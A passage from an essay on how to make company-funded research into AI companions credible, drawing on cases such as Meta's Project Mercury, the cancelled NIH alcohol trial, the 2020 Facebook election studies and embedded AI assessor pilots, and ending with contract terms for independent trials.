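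A different problem in social media research is that readers often can't tell who has worked with the companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or taken money from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. It found such ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% of the papers disclosed one. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

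Editors and reviewers had ties too. Of the papers whose academic editor the team could identify, 35% had an editor with a recent tie, and none of the published papers disclosed it. About 30% of the reviewers who had agreed to be named had one. Allowing for anonymous reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that about 80% of the papers had a tie among their authors, editors or reviewers.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts a researcher with a Microsoft grant as tied even when writing about Twitter, and the audit did not test whether tied papers reached conclusions more favourable to companies. Ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms work. This fits the suspicion that company money leads researchers to study users' choices rather than product design, though it doesn't prove it.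 Papers on mental health had roughly the average share of ties.

In the audit, only 21% of the 1,210 authors had a tie to the industry, so a company commissioning research has plenty of independent researchers to choose from. But authors with six or more of the audited papers almost always had a tie, so a company that recruits only well-known researchers will mostly get people who have worked with the industry before.

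### Project Mercury

In 2020 Meta and the survey firm Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. Participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then stopped the project, code-named Mercury, without publishing the results, according to a court filing described in Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). School districts suing Meta and other platforms had obtained the company's internal documents.

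Those documents attributed the result to the "existing media narrative" about Meta, presumably because participants had heard that Facebook was bad for them. One employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Meta Accused of Concealing Research on Social Media’s Mental Health Impact* reports that another compared suppressing the findings to the tobacco industry's behaviour. Meta replied that it had stopped the study because the methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*.

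One side chose the documents in the filing, and Meta's objection is reasonable, since participants' expectations can bias any deactivation experiment. But Meta could have foreseen that problem before the study began, and would have faced it whatever the result. If a company discovers a flaw only after seeing an unwelcome result, it can't expect outsiders to believe that it stopped the study because of the flaw.

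In the same year, Meta also took part in the far larger deactivation experiments by Allcott, Gentzkow and their colleagues, part of a project in which Meta had given up the right to censor findings. People in these experiments also felt better after leaving Facebook, though only slightly. The public learned about this result from a research paper, but learned about the other study's result from a lawsuit.

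### A government trial that lost its credibility

Giving the study to a public agency doesn't solve the problem if the agency needs the industry's money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) backed a $100 million trial of whether moderate drinking protects people from heart disease and diabetes. Researchers planned to assign about 7,800 people aged 50 and over to one drink a day or none, according to BioCentury's *NIH ends funding for alcohol study* (2018). NIH's alcohol institute committed $20 million, and other sources, chiefly alcohol companies, were to provide another $67.7 million.

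NIH cancelled its trial of moderate drinking in June 2018. An internal NIH investigation found that staff had improperly sought industry money and biased the grant process in favour of particular scientists, according to Scientific American's *Controversial Alcohol Study Cancelled by U.S. Health Agency*. *$100m alcohol study is cancelled amid pro-industry “bias”* reports that officials had told alcohol executives the trial could provide the "level of evidence necessary" to recommend alcohol as part of a healthy diet. The investigators doubted that the trial's findings would be "actionable or believable", according to PBS's *Controversial NIH study of moderate drinking will be terminated after scathing report* (2018).

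The trial was ruined without falsified data, even though it had random assignment, academic leadership and public oversight. Officials had raised the money by describing the answer the funders hoped for. The design also favored that answer, since the trial focused on diseases that moderate drinking might prevent and was too small and short to reveal much about cancer, which alcohol can cause.

A university team could easily make the same mistake with adult mode. If it tells OpenAI that a year-long trial could clear the way for a launch, critics will have good reason to distrust a reassuring result. The researchers should therefore publish their proposal, their pre-contract correspondence with the company, and the contract.

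### Independence by permission

The most ambitious attempt to protect outside researchers was Meta's collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election. Facebook (2020) promised preregistration, free access to the papers, de-identified data for other researchers and an independent observer. The academics chose the questions, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from the company.

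The observer was Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, who followed more than 500 hours of meetings. Wagner judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but advised against copying the arrangement, which he called "independence by permission". *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023) presents an interview with him about what he saw.

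The academics never had the raw data about individual users. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen. One team asked for data on which users followed which others, and Meta refused. After the journal Science accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that the company could have supplied network data, and that a different kind was already in use for another paper. This may have been a misunderstanding. But former employees told Wagner that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and were unlikely to volunteer anything. This seriously handicaps outsiders, who can't ask for data they don't know exists.

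Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers recommended starting with the experiments that changed or removed people's feeds, which they expected to have the smallest effects. This made practical sense because those experiments were the easiest to analyse. But the first headlines, almost three years after the election, largely cleared Facebook when 13 more papers were still to come.

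Meta then used the results to defend itself. Nick Clegg, its president of global affairs, wrote that there was little evidence that its platforms' key features "alone" caused harmful polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research*. Wagner said that nobody serious had claimed the features were the only cause. The academics did persuade Meta to hold back the statement until the papers were published.

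One experiment compared Facebook's usual feed with one that showed the newest posts first. Critics later pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to the usual feed during the experiment, and that the paper had not reported them. Some of the effect attributed to the ordinary algorithm may therefore have come from a temporary one. A study of a chatbot that is updated several times a year would have the same problem.

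Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says the outside researchers had full independence throughout. They were free to draw their own conclusions, which is a real achievement, but Meta controlled what they could see and which product changes they could test.

### Six arrangements compared

A developer has several alternatives to doing everything itself, and each gives up something.

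| Who runs the study | Can they randomise the real product? | Can they see the logs? | Can the company block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company and university together | Yes | Usually through the company | Depends on the contract |
| Academics with company data | Rarely | Only what the company supplies | Depends on the contract |
| Government institute | Only if the company agrees | Only if the company agrees | Not if it uses its own chatbot |
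| Regulator, or researchers it approves | Usually not | Yes, within the law's limits | No |
| Jointly funded body | If member companies agree | If member companies agree | No, if its rules forbid it |

In-house teams work fastest. They can notice that a new model encourages dependence and have it changed within a week, without waiting for a grant or a journal, so companies should keep doing this work. But after Project Mercury, outsiders have little reason to assume that the studies a company publishes are a fair sample of those it ran.

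Joint research such as OpenAI's with MIT adds outside expertise and scrutiny. In 2025, the team combined a month-long experiment with an analysis of real conversations, which no university could have done alone. But readers can't judge the independence of such research without seeing the contract, and a university lab that hopes for a second project has a reason to soften unfavorable findings from the first.

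Academics can keep more distance from a developer by asking it only for data. In 2022 Matti Vuorre and his colleagues published a study of 38,935 people who played one of seven video games. The publishers supplied records of playing time, and the researchers surveyed the players' well-being three times over six weeks. They found little or no effect of playing time on well-being, and shared their data so others could check. The study is a good model for measuring use accurately, but the researchers did not assign anyone to play more or less. They could study only publishers that agreed to help, and a company that suspects its product is harmful is less likely to agree.

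A government institute can study AI companions without having one to sell. The UK AI Security Institute and Oxford ran their trials of warm and cold chatbots with a model that anyone can download, so they needed no developer's permission or logs and could compare versions that a company might not want to test. However, they studied a chatbot they had built themselves, and few participants were already daily users of AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support. Kirk and colleagues report that these users made up 4% of the 2,028 people in the main trial, or about 80 people. A government that wants AI companies to invest in its country may also put pressure on an institute, so the institute's right to publish needs protection too.

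### Access by law

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets researchers approved by a national regulator demand internal data from very large platforms and search engines, so access doesn't depend on the company's goodwill. The researchers must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and study risks to society, which include serious harm to mental well-being. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025 and give the results of companies' own product tests as an example of data researchers can request. This access could make it much harder for a company to hide a study like Project Mercury.

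The law is of limited use for studying AI companions. It applies only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which leaves out small companion apps. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, but a company could argue that private romantic conversations with a chatbot aren't searches. Article 40 gives researchers access to data but doesn't let them run experiments, so most of their findings will be subject to the same confounding as other observational studies.

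In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions without accusing them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI's developer, how they measured and limited their AI companions' harm to children and teenagers. The orders can uncover studies that companies have kept private, but they can't provide evidence from trials that were never run. They also focus on minors, who aren't the intended users of adult mode. A similar inquiry into social media and video services took almost four years to produce a report.

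### A body that both sides pay for

The most promising long-term model is the Health Effects Institute, which the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry set up in 1980 to study vehicle emissions. Each provided half of its core funding. One committee chooses and oversees the studies, and a separate committee that had no part in choosing them reviews the results. The institute publishes the results whether or not they suit the funders.

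In the 1990s, after a Harvard study linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, industry groups facing expensive regulation wanted to examine the data, which contained confidential health information. The institute had an independent team reanalyse it. In 2000 that team largely confirmed the original findings, and critics found them harder to dismiss because industry had helped pay for the reanalysis.

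An institute that studies AI companions could collect money from every large developer in proportion to its users and match it with public money. No company would then be paying for the study of its own product, and researchers' funding would not depend on pleasing any one company. The institute could also run the same trial on several products, which would help show whether a harm came from one company's design or from companions in general.

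Carmakers had a legal reason to cooperate, because US clean-air law made them responsible for the health risks of their emission controls. AI developers have less reason to join a similar institute. Those with the riskiest products could stay out, and the members might all prefer to study something harmless. A government could fix this by making participation a condition of selling romantic AI companions, but setting up such a rule would take time. A company that wants an answer in the next two years will probably have to contract with a university, and would do well to keep the people who fund, conduct and review the work separate, as the institute does.

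### Could embedded assessors study users?

AI companies have recently begun to let outsiders work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. In November, OpenAI announced a first group of four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

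According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessments will examine how well the company's models behave, how its safeguards work and how it monitors its systems. None of that is research on users' mental health. But an outsider working inside OpenAI could in principle look at usage logs as well as test results, and would be more likely than the election researchers to find out what data the company has.

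*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which Transluce, a nonprofit, accepts no payment and controls its own report. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for the removal of non-public information. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI refused and take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full report.

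Anyone studying intimate conversations should ask for the same right to report refusals and a similar route for appeals. Other terms of the pilot would not suit this research. The pilot lasts six weeks, which is too short to observe how an AI companion affects users over a year. It also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A similar rule for unreleased features would block publication of the most useful study of adult mode, one that finishes before launch.

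Transluce itself says the arrangement is not comparable to an employee's access. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers, but it makes much less sense for a finding that a chatbot is making people lonelier, because users who knew could protect themselves.

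An assessor with generous access may still be limited in what it can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to say so, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust.

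Anthropic said that it was removing information that could help competitors build AI faster. A study of loneliness would contain little such information, because rivals can't use average well-being scores to build a better model, so psychological researchers can reasonably insist on much narrower redactions. Users' privacy is the greater obstacle, because psychologists need real conversations and the consent of the people who wrote them, while safety assessors can learn a lot from test conversations.

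### Why lawsuits discourage looking

In a US lawsuit, the people suing can demand a company's internal documents, which is how Project Mercury became public. Juries tend to punish a company more severely if it knew about a danger and did nothing. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise a developer not to measure whether its companion makes people dependent, or to let lawyers supervise the research so that it stays confidential.

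There is some evidence that companies restrict or shape their own research. In September 2025, two former Meta researchers told the US Senate that the company's lawyers had done this to research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied it. Wagner thinks company researchers need legal protection so they can share more data and speak more openly about how their platforms work.

Not doing the research also carries a legal risk. Courts can hold a manufacturer responsible for dangers it should have discovered, and a company that announces a long-term study and never runs it may have to explain that to a jury. A credible trial that found no serious harm could also help a company defend itself. But to a company already facing lawsuits over deaths, the danger of a bad result may well seem more immediate.

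Legislators could change these incentives by limiting the use of a company's safety research in lawsuits against it. US hospitals already have some protection of this kind for reports on medical errors that they send to approved safety organisations. The protection for AI companies should apply only to studies that they register in advance and publish in full. Without that condition, it would help companies hide another study like Project Mercury. It also should not protect a company that finds a serious harm and leaves the product unchanged.

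Compulsory research is a simpler remedy. Since 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration has been able to order drug companies to run further safety studies of medicines already on sale. If every developer of romantic AI companions had to run safety studies, starting one would no longer look like an admission that something was wrong, and lawyers could not advise against it.

### What to look for in the contract

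A reader deciding whether to trust a company-funded study should start with the contract. If the researchers won't publish it, that is a bad sign.

| Term | Reassuring | Worrying |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation key | An outside statistician creates and stores it | The company assigns people and describes the groups later |
| Analysis | University researchers run code they registered in advance | Company staff run it and send the results |
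| Publication | By a fixed date, whatever the result | When both sides agree |
| Redactions | Only personal data and security details | Any "non-public" information |
| Funding | The full budget, paid before recruitment | Instalments the company can stop |
| Replication | Other teams can rerun the analysis | Data "on request" |

The randomisation key is the list that shows who got which version of the product. OpenAI would need it to switch adult mode on for the right people, but wouldn't need to see their survey answers. The university would have the answers, with the groups labelled only A and B until it had finished its main analysis. Neither side could then work out the result early and quietly change the plan. Only the independent monitoring board would be able to see the result early.

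Someone also has to check that the company delivers what it promised. If it gave the adult-mode group a kinder or more capable model, the feature could look safer than it was. The researchers could include a few dozen of their own test accounts in each group, send the same messages from all of them every week, and compare the replies. The contract should also require the company to record every change to the product, so that the researchers know about the changes before they publish.

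The university should analyse the data itself, with company engineers available to explain what each variable means. The company may have perhaps thirty days to check a draft for factual errors and private information, but it should not be able to delay the paper beyond that. It should agree to make no public claims about the results before the paper appears. If the company ends the trial early, the researchers should keep the data collected so far and publish them with the company's stated reason.

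Limits on what the company can redact have to be specific. It should never be able to remove effect sizes, the number of participants who dropped out, or the chatbot versions used in the study. An outside arbitrator should decide whether it can remove anything else, and the researchers should state in the paper what kind of information was removed.

A large developer can afford to pay for the research in advance. If recruiting, surveying and supporting each participant cost $500, a year-long trial with 8,000 people would cost $4 million. The company could pay this into an account controlled by the university or an independent trustee, with enough set aside for participants' care after the trial. Access to data needs the same protection as the money, because a company that can't cancel the grant could still end the study by withholding the data.

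Other researchers should be able to rerun the analysis on a secure server without removing anyone's conversations from it. This would reveal mistakes in the calculations, but it can't show whether a new group of users would react the same way. To test that, the company would have to keep the tested version of the chatbot and let a second team it did not choose repeat the trial with new users.
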